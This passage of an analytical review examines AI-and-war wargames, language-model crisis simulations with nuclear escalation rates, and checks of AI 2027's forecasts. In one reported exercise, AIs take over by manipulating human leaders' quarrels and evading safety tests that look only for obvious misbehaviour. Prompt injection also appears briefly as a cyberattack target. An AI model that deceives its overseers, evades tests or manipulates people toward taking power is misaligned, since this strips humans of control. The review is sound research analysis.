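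A participant in two of these exercises has described their outcomes. In one, the American president was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players would expect of a real one, and led an international agreement to pause, so the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent country and wanted to avoid both extinction and American dominance, but the AIs won easily.

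The participant attributes the outcomes to the two countries' very different bargaining positions. If the talks failed, America would probably win the race, accepting some risk of losing control of its AI, and China would probably lose. So when America proposed a pause, China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, and it couldn't persuade even a trading partner like Brazil to support its counterproposal. When China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and wasn't afraid. *AI 2040: Plan A* also begins with an alarmed American president, and these two games suggest that the plan wouldn't work nearly as well if China were alarmed and America weren't.

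But this is only one game of each kind. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and pushed for a deal earlier, and he wanted to try again. With nine months to go, China also had little time to gain leverage.

In the game with the cautious China, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute, the sort of attack that MAIM's supporters discuss. This made Taiwan more important, because its new chips made up a larger share of the compute that was left. For example, if the world's data centres hold 40 months' worth of Taiwan's production, one more month of production adds 2.5%. If missiles destroy three-quarters of the data centres, it adds 10%. An attack meant to end the race could therefore move the fighting to Taiwan, because neither side could accept the other controlling the island.

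The AIs were so persuasive that they didn't need weapons to take over. Every important leader had AI advisers, and the AIs turned each quarrel between humans to their own advantage. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly checked for obvious misbehaviour, which these AIs avoided. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. In the game, the players and the facilitator decide how persuasive an AI is, so this result depends heavily on what they already believe.

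The 25 or so exercises behind *AI 2027* would be much more useful as evidence if there were a count of how many ended in war, a treaty or an AI takeover. Without one, they mainly help explain where the scenario's ideas came from. They can't confirm the scenario, because the organisation that ran them also wrote it.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND puts all its players on the same side. They act as senior American officials who have to advise the president during a crisis, in a two-hour meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. Girven, writing for the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or roughly 13 players a session. The players included policymakers, researchers and people from industry. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* has since put the count at "hundreds" of simulations.

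Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to an arms race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) draws on six runs of it. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

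The players disagreed about what to do, mainly because they disagreed about what AGI was. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

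In the simple model of preventive war, the side that is behind attacks if it thinks its rival is likely enough to become dominant. RAND's players were on the leading side, or close to it, and they disagreed about how likely dominance was, with no good way to check. They wanted the government to be able to test quickly whether a company's claim was true and whether being first would matter for long. If officials in Washington can't tell whether an American company has built AGI, officials in Beijing would presumably find it even harder.

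These exercises show which beliefs lead people to recommend risky measures, and their players are closer to real policymaking than most of those in Intelligence Rising. They can't show whether a crisis would end in war, because nobody plays China and the game stops when the advice reaches the president. A player can recommend a threat without facing an opponent who defies it.

RAND's other scenarios are less about China. In one, players respond to an attack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players thought success would depend mostly on work done before the crisis, including tougher infrastructure, a detailed plan and the ability to analyse a cyberattack quickly. Fast analysis would also help to keep the peace between countries, because a government that can't tell a rogue AI from a foreign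 army's hackers could easily retaliate against the wrong one. The proposals in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) include early warning of biological threats and better intelligence.

### Do different games give the same result?

The clearest result across these games is that governments act too late. Intelligence Rising's players negotiate in the last turn, RAND's players find that normal procedures are too slow, and the cautious China in the AI Futures Project's exercise runs out of time. But all these games assume that AI will advance very quickly, and players go through the crisis in an afternoon or less. They would probably panic less if the scenarios spread the same events over twenty years.

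Across these games, people also become more willing to take risks when they think the first country to build the most powerful AI will dominate the rest. This finding is a little stronger because it appears in games with quite different rules. In Intelligence Rising, this belief makes the losing side attack, and in RAND's exercises it makes American officials favour more aggressive measures even though no opponent is in the room.

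The two games differ on how a careful China fares. In Intelligence Rising, it often does well because it can nationalise its companies more easily than America can, which sometimes gives it a decisive advantage in cyber power, and because it has no elections to disrupt its plans. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a careful China fails because America has most of the compute and won't negotiate. The Chinese players wanted much the same thing in both games, so their success seems to have depended mostly on the strengths the designers gave China at the start.

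## Defence wargames with AI-enabled forces

In defence wargames, both sides already have AI and use it to fly drones, choose targets, break into networks or advise commanders. They fight over something other than AI, usually Taiwan. These games therefore mostly lack the motive for preventive war found in *AI 2027* and in role-play games about the AI race, where the losing side may attack to stop its rival from building a more powerful AI. The designers want to know who would use AI better in battle, and whether AI would make a crisis harder to stop.

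### Drones over Taiwan

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) studied how drones had performed in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, then used a tabletop exercise to develop ways of using them in a war over Taiwan. It concluded that China would benefit more from drones than the United States or Taiwan if it invaded at that time. China already had a large and varied fleet of fairly cheap drones, while American drones would need more range and endurance, which would make them more expensive.

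People still pilot most drones, so AI plays a smaller role in drone warfare than the term "swarm" implies. Drones have had the biggest effect when they found targets for artillery or for other drones. CNAS calls this an evolution in warfare and not yet a revolution, but it wants the United States to buy cheap kamikaze drones with simple autonomy, which could overwhelm the air defences of a Chinese invasion fleet.

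CNAS also suggests storing shorter-range drones on Taiwan before a war, because delivering them under fire would be slow and dangerous. It warns that Washington would have to weigh this against the geostrategic risk. Beijing might see the deliveries as preparations for war, or it might attack before they were complete.

Other games have produced more favourable results. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that US Air Force simulations showed that swarms of cheap, networked and highly autonomous drones could decide whether Taiwan held out. CNAS and the Air Force may both be right, because CNAS was judging the forces that existed in 2024, while a game's designer can give the American side a swarm it doesn't own yet.

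### A cyberattack on American ports

On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played the American government in an exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An AI agent called Red Kraken played China. Its designers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. People made all the American decisions, whereas in some other crisis games language models play every government.

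Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a scenario in which a huge Chinese military exercise effectively quarantined Taiwan in the summer of 2027. The players couldn't tell whether China wanted to apply pressure, blockade the island or invade it. Meanwhile, suspected Chinese hackers were attacking the ports, railways and airports that America would need to move its forces.

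Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved AI and included logistics software and prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

The Americans first spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. In the second move, the Americans protected the main transport hubs, so the agent also attacked the commercial software and IT firms that connect shippers with the military. In the third, it attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, corrupting the data instead of shutting the system down. CSIS thinks China could use such attacks to delay American forces at a crucial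 moment while leaving Washington unsure whether a war had begun.

The rules made some Chinese success very likely. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every target. An attacker that knows this needs six tokens to win a target, so it can win

30 ÷ 6 = 5

of the ten. Leaving some targets bare to protect the others doesn't help, because the attacker can then take the bare ones cheaply. The agent's choice of targets is therefore more informative than the fact that it got through.

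CSIS says the exercise showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The exercise showed that an agent can find gaps and move towards them, but no one knows whether Chinese commanders would choose the same gaps, because China has never fought a war with these tools. CSIS also urged Congress to fund more games with AI agents, like the one it had just run.

Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members taking part, took the exercise as a reason to call for "a decisive American lead in the AI race", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). But the exercise didn't compare a larger American lead with a smaller one, so it couldn't show whether a larger lead would have kept the ports open. Its 2027 date was also pessimistic, because American intelligence agencies had said earlier in the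 year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan then, as Defense One noted.

### When machines act faster than people

Several years before the drone and congressional exercises, which were mainly about other subjects, RAND ran a game about how a war begins for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game's future, China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and everyone has AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

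The designers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but the fighting in the game grew until people died. Lead author Yuna Wong recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that "it was a different game after that". The machines had escalated in ways that the players did not expect and failed to control.

Players also signalled resolve by changing how autonomously their systems operated, much as a government might put its forces on alert. Such a threat is believable partly because a commander who has let a machine fire by itself has less power to hold it back. But the rival, which may also be relying on machines, has to notice the change and understand it. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at reading such signals, especially attempts to back down. If so, a government could find it harder to signal that it wants to calm a crisis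 than that it is willing to escalate.

This was one exploratory game, played before anyone had much experience of such weapons, so people had to imagine how the machines would behave.

In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran a game with a similar theme in Washington. Congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese officials during a Taiwan crisis. The journalist Joshua Keating took part and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The game illustrated how an AI-enabled defensive system could cause a crisis to escalate out of control. But the danger was written into the script, and people in Washington were imagining Beijing's reaction, a weakness the game shares with Intelligence Rising.

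Governments can reduce some of this danger without trusting each other. CNAS and Hoover held a tabletop exercise on how uncrewed ships and aircraft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the players concluded that America and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own machines even if China refused to do the same or agreed and then cheated. Such rules, unlike a treaty to slow AI development, help a country that follows them even if its rival cheats, because drones that keep a safe distance have fewer accidents.

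The main argument against fearing machine speed is that leaders will keep the biggest decisions for themselves. An essay in AI Frontiers argues that no government will let machines decide to launch nuclear weapons, but it still lists machine speed among the ways AI could push people towards war. In RAND's game, escalation began well below the nuclear level. Automated systems may already have sunk ships and killed sailors by the time a president has to decide about nuclear weapons.

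### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used matched games to test whether the presence of a crew explained the different responses.

Seven teams, with 28 players in all, played American military planners. In mostly identical briefings, they were told that Katunia, a fictional country, had shot down an unarmed American surveillance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a drone, while the other three were told that it was a plane and that its crew of four had been lost.

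None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, and all three of the others did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the three teams that wanted strikes could have been any three of the seven. There are 35 ways to pick three teams from seven, so the chance of this exact split would be

1 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.03.

That is strong evidence for such a small study, but much weaker evidence of how often a country would not retaliate for the loss of a drone. Even if planners in that position recommended strikes half the time, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four teams held back.

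The drone teams' plans also carried some risk. One team wanted fighter jets to escort later drone flights, and threatened to retaliate with force if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would have put crews back within range of Katunia's missiles, so a mild response to the first incident could have made a second one worse.

Drones might also cause more incidents. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky to the country that sends them. According to Space Daily, Lin-Greenberg argues in a later book that states use drones more readily in disputes but are less likely to retaliate when they lose one.

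The two effects pull in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger. Suppose drones lead a country to fly five times as many risky missions, and each mission is a fifth as likely to start a wider fight. The total danger is then

5 × 1/5 = 1

times what it was, or exactly the same. With ten times as many missions it would double. Lin-Greenberg's games began after the shootdown, so they provide evidence only about the fraction.

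The drones in these games had human pilots on the ground. If an autonomous drone attacked someone, its owner might truthfully say that no person ordered the attack, and the victim would have to decide whether to believe that.

### An experiment that found little effect

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* disputes the idea that AI makes crises less stable. It argues that earlier claims relied on literature reviews, alternative scenarios and illustrative games, and that nobody had tested them. In early 2023 CSIS ran a randomised experiment with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security.

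All the players took the role of Green State, which has promised to defend its small ally Orange State against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how much its government and armed forces relied on it. The players did not know that Purple's moves were the same in every game. A dispute at sea led to missile strikes on Orange that killed four Green advisers. Purple then hit Green's satellites, warning radars and bomber bases and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

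The two groups behaved similarly. In the first round they chose similar mixes from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, and nobody relied on force alone. They later gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war. They differed most clearly in the last round, when the players who knew less about Purple's AI chose a harsher, though still non-nuclear, military response. These players argued that a strong blow was the best way to stop the fighting from spreading.

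The CSIS experiment compared a group that knew about its rival's AI with one that did not. Both groups' rivals had AI, so the experiment could not show whether AI itself matters. That would have required a third group whose rival had none, which CSIS recommends for future work. The experiment is therefore too narrow to support CSIS's conclusions that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and that national security officials should stop worrying about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

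The groups were also small, with 14 or 15 people in each. If ignorance about Purple's AI doubled the share of players who chose a harsh response, from 30% to 60%, an experiment of this size would miss the effect more often than not. CSIS's failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

The one clear difference needs some caution too. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If there were no real differences, and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one of six would pass the usual 5% test by luck is

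1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

But there was a hint of the same pattern in the first round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of move ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Those who knew less preferred medium-strength moves, which were meant to test what Purple could do. The difference in the last round is probably real, but it needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

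None of this resolves RAND's concern about speed. The CSIS players tried to slow the crisis down and looked for ways to talk to Purple's leaders, and real officials might well do the same. But the players took part in rounds against a fixed script, so no machine could act while they were still talking.

### Does more information calm a crisis?

If leaders use more force when they know less about a rival's AI, sharing some information about it could make both sides safer. This fits Fearon's theory, in which war can start because each side misjudges the other. Drones might also help by watching for an attack. Lin-Greenberg describes an argument by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, who call this "deterrence by detection". A country has less hope of a surprise attack if it knows its rival will see the troops gathering.

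Players in both CSIS groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors, but some feared that Purple's AI would misclassify them as preparations for war. CSIS thinks this is unlikely because extra surveillance is common and war is rare, so an AI trained on past events should classify the surveillance as routine. That reasoning holds if the AI is built to be right as often as possible. But builders of a warning system may care much more about never missing an attack, and would then accept more false alarms.

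Accurate information can also make an attack more attractive. For example, sensors that could find a rival's hidden missile launchers would increase the advantage of striking first. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, studied a similar problem with 580 players in a game about cyberattacks on nuclear forces. Players who feared that hackers had breached their systems didn't rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident in their own cyberattacks, because this encouraged them to target the rival's nuclear forces. The game was not about AI, but it is by far the largest of these experiments.

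A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike may also take more risks with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident they could strike back have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Better sensors on one side could therefore lead the other to automate more of its response.

The information may also be wrong. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reports that a false report about a Chinese ship spread through the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly doubted a computer's warning of an American missile launch. People were involved in both cases, but the officers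 in 2026 began planning to intercept the ship.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) fear that AI will also overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. A president who receives fifty reports in an hour may be less likely to notice the false one than a president who receives five. This argument partly depends on the one about speed, because better information would calm a crisis only if leaders had time to check it.

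### How far to trust these games

Wargame designers have to decide how well the AI works before play begins. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) rewrote the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop wargame to include autonomous vehicles and vehicles whose crews had AI to help them understand the battlefield. Such a game can show how troops might use vehicles with the assumed capabilities, but not whether engineers can build them or whether they will work in mud and under electronic jamming.

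A wargame's subject also shapes its result. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) explored how long-range underwater drones could help the United States deter or counter Chinese action against Taiwan. Players who are looking for uses for a weapon will usually find some. The Atlantic Council discusses the drones' technical and tactical limits, but a buyer would also need to know whether the navy would do better to spend the same money on mines or missiles.

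Sponsors may have a stake in the results. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, helped pay for *Algorithmic Stability*, which advises the Pentagon to expand its experiments with AI. This funding does not prove bias, and the experiment's weaknesses are visible in its design regardless of who paid for it, but the funding is a reason for someone with other backing to repeat the experiment.

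Secrecy is harder to get around. Lin-Greenberg set his games in invented countries so that military officers could take part without revealing classified information. CSIS also invented countries, but to keep players' opinions about China and America from affecting the results. In both cases, the players have to guess how a fictional government thinks. A classified game can be based on real weapons and war plans, but outsiders can't check its rules or find out how many times its designers ran it before they got the result they announced.

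Even a single game can be valuable if it changes how officials think. In 1983 an American wargame called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that governments could control a nuclear war once it began, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025).

To support a claim that AI makes war more or less likely, researchers need to repeat games under different conditions and compare the results. CSIS's *Lights Out?* did this for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, running a game 26 times and varying conditions such as how far China was willing to escalate, but it did not study AI. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of military AI. A useful one would have some players face a rival without AI, some a rival whose AI they understood, and some a rival whose AI they did not understand.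 It would also let the machines keep acting while the players deliberated.

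## Crisis games played by language models

Researchers can repeat a crisis game under different conditions much more cheaply if language models play it instead of people. They can run one scenario hundreds of times and change a single detail, such as a deadline or a sentence in the instructions. These games are therefore the nearest thing to controlled experiments on AI and war, although they measure only the behaviour of the models.

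### How the games work

A researcher writes a prompt that describes the country the model leads or advises, that country's goals and the events so far. The model usually picks its move from a menu. In the Taiwan crisis in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), for example, the American menu lists a 10% cut in chip exports to China as medium severity and a complete halt as high. A program works out the consequences, and the next turn begins.

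In an influential 2024 design, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each game ten times. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation.

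On this scale, one nuclear attack cancels out 30 peace moves (60 ÷ 2), so a model that picked its actions at random would look warlike. Elbaum and Panter found signs that randomness affects the scores. When they reran the game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and lowered its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, the average escalation score fell by 48%.

### The 2024 comparisons with people

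In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to people and language models. The people, 107 national security experts in 21 teams, advised the President on a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first set the rules for using a new AI weapon, then responded after it killed some of the militia. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each simulated 80 games with teams of six.

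Of the game's 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on eight. With only 21 human teams, the study could have missed moderate differences, so these figures may overstate the resemblance. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second.

The President's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. When the researchers added these priorities to the prompt, the share of games in which GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese boats rose by about 17 percentage points. The model may have acted on the first two priorities at the expense of the third. Whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, which the researchers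 call "farcical harmony".

George Mason University got nearly the opposite result from a similar Taiwan scenario in December 2023. In that game, described in *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), a human National Security Council and one simulated by GPT-4 each faced a China played by university staff. The humans threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. GPT-4 mostly recommended talks and defensive measures. China backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

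Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's caution encouraged the attack. That is possible, but this was a single game, and the players representing China were Americans who heard some of the human council's discussions.

### Nuclear crises between frontier models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced what they would do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

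Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) mentions only threats. Payne's paper gives 95% for both nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use, but the figure for use may be a little high because it counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are threats. In the clearest exception, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

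All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, even when losing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It also went from losing every game against the other models to winning 75%. In one case it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes just before the deadline.

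But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they were warned that defeat would end the country's independence. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

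The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne finds the models' refusal to make concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the rules partly explain it, since conceding usually meant losing territory.

Some of the games tested the preventive motive that Fearon described, with one power rising and the other declining. In all of these games, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. This result is less impressive because their instructions seem to have suggested the argument. One of Claude's explanations cites an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again".

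### What happens when the goal changes

League and Dawson expected similar escalation when AI players took the roles of Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, there were no demonstrations either. Nuclear weapons were used only in the third version, in which the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

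Each version was run only a few times, so the results can't give a reliable rate of nuclear use. Still, it is striking that Red didn't use its new weapons until it also had a goal that might require them.

An instruction can also make a model more cautious. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and military representatives. Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model sent armed coast guard ships, stopped Arctic oil exports, complained to the United Nations and released staged footage of the incident. It made no nuclear threats in the game's five turns.

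Experts on Russia thought the model's behavior was too rational, since the real Kremlin takes more risks and makes more dramatic threats. But this was only one game, and the prompt included a penalty for escalation, so the model's restraint is weak evidence of how it would have acted without the penalty.

### One model in three studies

Three research teams tested GPT-5.2 on very different tasks. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate, and collected about 380,000 answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching them won the game immediately, and the other side could not retaliate.

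| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country, with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Lead a country, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move, when launching guarantees victory | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and position |

Part of the gap arises because a long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. At 2% a turn, the chance of at least one use in 20 turns would be

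1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33,

which is more than enough to account for the 17%. But the games with deadlines lasted only 11 turns on average, which would give about 20%, not 100%. Most of the remaining difference must come from the tasks.

Payne's earlier *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) used a simpler task in which models could negotiate, match a rival's move or escalate. They escalated in only one of more than 700 decisions.

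### Why do the models escalate?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the models' escalation on the text used to train them. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it.

Touchent found some support for this by changing the language in which a model reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch nuclear weapons. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt in English both times. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral concerns that were not in the prompt, perhaps because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims. But GPT-5.2 and several other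 models launched nearly every time in both languages.

A model can also de-escalate because its training text describes how a real crisis ended. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), 93% of the paths in a game based on the Cuban Missile Crisis ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, as it did historically, whatever else had happened in the game.

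The task a model is given seems to affect how far it escalates more than its knowledge of de-escalation does. Elbaum and Panter gave their model a 50-word summary of research on controlling escalation, and its average escalation score fell by only 8%. When they instead asked it to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, the score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They tested only one small model, with ten runs per version.

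The lack of real stakes probably contributes too. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. People also take nuclear war less seriously in abstract games, as RAND's mathematicians found in the 1950s. But none of these games had real stakes, so this can't explain why Red used nuclear weapons in only one version of the border dispute.

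Models also differ from one another. Given the same crises, ERNIE recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 8% of its answers and GLM in 23%, according to Jensen and colleagues. Payne suspects that training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate unless it was about to lose. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this, but a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its decision. The language experiment is better evidence that reasoning affects decisions, because when it changed the reasoning, the decisions changed too.

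The goals and rules seem to explain most of the differences between studies, while training helps explain why models differ within the same study. League and Dawson propose testing this with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario. The model would choose from a menu of actions in some runs and act freely in others, and in each group it would sometimes set its own goal and sometimes receive one. If nuclear use depended mainly on the goal, the results of earlier studies would reflect the instructions given to the models more than the models' own leanings.

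To test the effect of training text, researchers would need otherwise similar models trained on different material. To test the effect of unreal stakes, they would need people to play the same games with the same instructions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had eight models play a dispute over Greenland, calls such a human comparison the strongest next step.

### Models as advisers

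Panda and Reddie rightly argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. Giving a model the name of a country doesn't give it a real government's rival ministries, voters or party factions, or leaders who could die in the war. Lamparth's simulated advisers failed to reproduce even an argument in a meeting. A high rate of nuclear use in these games is therefore no reason to think Washington or Beijing more likely to start a war.

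League and Dawson reply that people and AI may make future decisions together, so the models' behaviour would matter in its own right. Payne made a similar point in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), saying that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but that models already advise human strategists.

None of these studies measured how much a model's advice changes an official's decision. The closest evidence comes from George Mason's Taiwan game, where GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid that the human council hadn't considered. The council members said afterwards that they would probably have adopted many of these ideas if someone had proposed them.

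Such advice can also change when the same question is repeated, which an official who asked only once would not discover. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times. For 24% of the crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some of its answers and something milder in others.

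## How the scenarios compare with events so far

Dated forecasts, unlike wargames, can be proved wrong. *AI 2027* has been public for 20 months and *Situational Awareness* for two and a half years, so some of their forecasts can now be checked against events. Their claims about technology, such as test scores and company revenue, have been fairly accurate, although AI has improved more slowly than the scenario in *AI 2027* requires. Hardly any of their claims about what governments will do can be checked yet, because the forecast dates haven't arrived.

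### How fast AI has moved

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The market value of OpenAI shows roughly how such a figure works. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and expected AI companies to reach a value of $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months. On a simple count of months, the pace was

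2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33,

or 33%. OpenAI's revenue did better, reaching about $20 billion a year when the scenario had predicted $18 billion.

The graders worked out a pace for each of 15 predictions, sorted the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. This gave an overall pace of 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. Without the categories, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. But seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, most of which was growing on schedule. The graders thought averaging the predictions directly would give compute too much weight, since they were much less sure what AI would be able to do with a given amount of it.

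Some of the scores depend heavily on which version of the forecast is used. The research organisation METR measures AI by the length of the programming tasks it can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a person would need. On this measure, AI was progressing at 104% of the pace in the project's own model of an AI 2027 world, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the project had published, which contained an error. The result is clearer on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on fixing faults in real software. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%.

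The lowest score, 17%, was for the prediction that matters most to the argument about war, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. That left its estimate for the end of the year close to its original estimate for the beginning. The score is therefore poor evidence that the speed-up grew slowly.

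The underlying data are thin too. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later surveyed its technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. But the survey relied on people's impressions of their own work, and it covered newer tools than the trial did. Research as a whole also speeds up much less than coding does, because experiments need compute.

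By August 2026 the project put the overall pace at about 75%. If both figures count from April 2025, AI got through about 5.9 months of the story in the first nine months (0.65 × 9) and 12 months of it in the first sixteen (0.75 × 16). In the seven months between the two dates, the pace was then

(12 − 5.9) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.87,

so progress in 2026 was a good deal closer to the scenario than progress in 2025.

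### What the pace means for the dates

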